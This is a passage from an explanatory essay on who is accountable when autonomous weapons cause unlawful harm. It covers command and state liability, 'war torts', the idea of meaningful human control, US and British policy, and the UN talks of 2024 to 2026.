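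The doctrine still applies if there is a human subordinate between the commander and the weapon. If an operator sends an autonomous drone into a village to kill civilians, he commits the crime and the drone is his weapon. A commander who knew of the plan and did nothing could be guilty under either treaty.

Distance can also protect commanders from criminal liability. In 2018, the Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate troops in a foreign country. That argument might be weaker for autonomous drones, because a commander in another country may be able to ground the whole fleet with one message.

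### Liability without a guilty subordinate

Prosecutors do not need to rely on command responsibility if the commander committed the offence directly. The first commander in the example used a weapon, so they could treat her as the attacker instead of as the drone's superior. They would then have to prove her state of mind.

The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Taking a bad risk is usually not enough, so the careless commander would probably escape conviction at the International Criminal Court. Other courts have been stricter with defendants. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces during the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" attacking civilians could include attacking them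 recklessly.

National law also covers lesser degrees of fault. American military law punishes dereliction of duty and can treat killing through culpable negligence as involuntary manslaughter. British service law makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently. A commander might well be charged under laws like these, but only if they had been careless.

States can also be liable. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A person launches the drone, so the state is still responsible even if the drone chose the target. The state can be liable without proof that any particular officer was guilty.

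This route can be very slow. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda at the International Court of Justice in 1999 over Ugandan troops' conduct on its territory, and the court set compensation at $325 million in 2022. Only a state can bring a case there, so victims depend on their own government to take up their claims. A state may also owe nothing if its forces took all feasible precautions and the attack was an honest mistake, because the state may not have broken any rule.

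Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed another solution in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must pay compensation. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the factories and railways of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many people without anyone intending it and encouraged the growth of modern tort law. She would hold states liable for serious violations of the laws of war that autonomous weapons cause, even if nobody acted with criminal intent. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to civilians whom states injure in any attack, even a lawful one.

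War torts would help in the case of the careful commander, since the families would receive compensation without anyone having to treat him as a criminal. They would also give states a reason to test their weapons, though its strength would depend on how much compensation they had to pay. Suppose a weapon causes two wrongful attacks a year, and better testing would prevent one of them at a cost of $8 million a year. Testing would save the state money only if it had to pay more than $8 million for each attack.

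Compensation would be difficult to establish because states would have to agree to it, and those with the most autonomous weapons would have the most to pay. A rich state might also treat the payments as a routine expense. A finance ministry can pay for a mistake without anyone in the chain of command having to explain it, so compensation works better alongside accountability for particular officers than as a replacement for it.

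### What "meaningful human control" means

Many campaigners want to prevent the gap rather than compensate for it. They usually demand "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised from 2013. The coalition Stop Killer Robots claims in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that "meaningful responsibility and accountability" are possible only with such control.

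Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and understood his or her own moral responsibility for it.

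Having a person approve each target is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An officer who clicks "approve" on a hundred targets a day without understanding the software fails the tracing condition. The careful commander seems to satisfy that condition, although he approved no particular target. However, his drone failed to track a very important reason, the white flag. The careless commander fails both conditions, because nobody knew whether the drone would respond properly to farmland and she did not understand what it could do there.

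Campaigners are right that autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame, but they go too far in claiming that nobody is accountable. An inquiry can require a commander to explain a decision even if she had too little control over what followed to be blamed for it, and its most useful finding may be how little control she had.

### What the United States and Britain require

The January 2023 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which differs from the campaigners' phrase. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

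The directive therefore requires human judgement, but it does not require a person to approve each target. In 2018, the United States told the UN expert group that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that human judgement over the use of force did not necessarily mean manual control. An officer who chooses the area, the time and the type of target could satisfy the directive. Both commanders in the example might claim to have done so, but only one took the "care" that the directive also requires.

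The directive also assigns duties to people far above the commander. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the services field them. Some weapons are exempt, including certain defences of bases and ships that operators supervise, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Commanders later rely on the evidence these reviews produce, so reviewers who approve a weapon without realistic tests ought to answer for that.

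Britain asks for a little more, requiring some form of human control as well as an identifiable person to be responsible. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand, so control may end when the drone takes off. One of the policy's ethical principles is that human responsibility must be clear, with "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life.

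### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement. Russia and the United States argued that existing law was enough. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that others wanted new rules to close supposed accountability gaps in that law, which places obligations on states and people but not on machines (Al-Monitor, 2026).

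The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" under a responsible chain of command, and for limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Under the draft, a weapon could not significantly change its own mission, including by learning in flight, without human intervention. People had to be able to deactivate it in time, or it had to be able to disable itself.

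The draft stated that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that states and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions" about these weapons. This wording rules out blaming the drone, but it allows for cases where nobody is to blame. The careful commander could be responsible for his decisions and still deserve no blame, because they were good ones.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after several late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text still describes human control and judgement as necessary to comply with international law. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability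 were removed.

Those deletions affect commanders directly, because a commander can foresee what a weapon will do only if it is reasonably predictable. Investigators also need the weapon to leave a trace if they are to find out why it attacked. Without these requirements, the report calls for control but says less about what makes control possible. According to the transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, however, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the agreed measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. At the same meeting, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, which could let a state claim control on almost any terms.

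The word "human" was also in dispute. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". According to the transcript, in den Bosch described the result as "control and human judgment". If the report uses the same order, a government might argue that a computer can exercise control as long as a person has judged the plan.

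| Text | What it says | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Judgement and care, but not approval of each target |
| British policy, 2022 | Clear human responsibility and "context-appropriate human involvement" | A name and some control, possibly only before launch |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" | Judgement, control and a responsible chain of command |
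| UN report, September 2026 | Control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law | Judgement and control, with less about how to achieve them |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also wanted limits on targets. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Those objects stay military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

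These limits would do more to narrow the responsibility gap than another statement that humans remain responsible. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk to those who are wounded or surrendering. A ban on using autonomous weapons against people would have prohibited the attack in Sparrow's example, since the aircraft could not lawfully have targeted soldiers. The ban would not have fully protected the radar crew, who were standing next to a lawful target.

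The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was to decide the next step. By then, 76 states had told the experts' meetings that they supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and 163 had backed a call for them in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead, as KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reported, while the ICRC wanted binding rules within a year.

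On 21 November 2026, UN delegates announced a compromise on autonomous weapons. A group of experts will spend two years developing an agreement and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

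The existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. KPBS concluded that the weapons would remain unregulated for at least two years, but that is true only of rules written specially for them. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said that at present "the commander remains accountable." The new group still has to decide how much control a commander must have before launching such a weapon.
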